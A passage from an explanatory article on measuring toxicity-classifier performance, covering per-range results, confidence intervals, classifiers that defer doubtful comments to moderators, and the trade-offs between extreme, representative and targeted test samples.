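A table below the overall figures should give the results for each score range. Readers can use it to recalculate the overall figures for a site with a different mix of scores, and to see whether the classifier does poorly on mid-range texts despite a good average. It should also give the number of labelled texts in each range, because recall estimated from three toxic comments is very imprecise.

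The usual formula for confidence intervals wrongly puts the uncertainty for a range at zero when the sample from that range contains no toxic comments or no mistakes. Sawade and colleagues saw intervals shrink to a single point for this reason. If 250 comments sampled from the lowest range included no toxic ones, the true rate there could still be as high as 1.5%, the upper end of an exact 95% interval. At that rate, the range would contain about 1,300 toxic comments, and recall on the pool could be 46% rather than the estimated 64%.

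More elaborate sampling can also produce intervals that are too narrow. Liu and colleagues tested a method that used early labels to decide where to collect the rest, then pooled all the labels. Its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

### Classifiers that abstain

Some moderation systems leave out doubtful comments on purpose, by passing them to a person. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, studied classifiers that send a fixed share of comments to moderators and decide the rest themselves. They measured accuracy over all the comments, including those the moderators handled:

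combined accuracy = classifier's accuracy + a × e

where a is the share of comments sent for review and e is the share of those on which the classifier would have been wrong. Suppose a classifier that is 96.3% accurate sends 5% of comments to moderators and would have been wrong on 40% of them. Combined accuracy is then 96.3% + 0.05 × 40%, or 98.3%.

This differs from an extreme sample in who handles the difficult comments. The classifier sets aside comments on which it has low confidence, people decide them, and the report includes how many there were. An extreme sample leaves out texts based on a different tool's scores, and the classifier will still have to label similar texts in use. A platform can use the share sent for review to estimate how much time moderators will need, but leaving texts out of an extreme sample does not reduce the platform's work.

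Kivlichan and colleagues trained their models on comments from Wikipedia discussions and tested them on comments from news sites, which had different topics and vocabulary. Sending moderators the comments with the least certain predictions consistently worked better than sending those with the highest toxicity scores.

Their formula assumes that moderators are always right. That is optimistic, because the comments that are hard for a classifier are often the ones people disagree about. If moderators were wrong on 20% of the comments they reviewed, combined accuracy in the example would be 97.3%, and the review would have only half the benefit.

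### Where extreme samples and targeted tests fit

An extreme sample is a cheap sanity check. If a new classifier can't separate the most toxic texts in a pool from the least toxic, there is little point in paying people to label the rest. An AUC near zero on such a sample would suggest a simple fault, such as swapped labels. An extreme sample can also be a first test of whether a model has an ability, as in the self-diagnosis experiment. Researchers should say that the sample is extreme wherever they report the score.

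A representative sample goes out of date as topics and slang change, so a platform needs a fresh one from time to time. It also represents only the place it came from. In HateDay, political hatred made up 66% of the hate speech in the German sample. Religious hatred made up 41% in the Indian sample and was absent from the Kenyan one, so a classifier that misses attacks on religion could do well in Kenya and badly in India.

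Random samples also contain few examples of rare harms. In Civil Comments, one comment in 430 is a threat, so researchers would have to label about 86,000 random comments to find 200 threats. The main test set in *SIRF* is a sample of 1,000 items from the live system, which is too few to draw conclusions about the rarer kinds of violation. The paper uses a second set for those, with about 200 examples of each kind.

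Targeted tests like this can reveal that a classifier misses veiled threats or flags harmless mentions of a minority group. Researchers should report these results separately from those on the representative sample. If a classifier caught 60% of toxic comments in a random sample and 90% in a set of written test cases, the combined rate would depend on how many test cases the researchers wrote.
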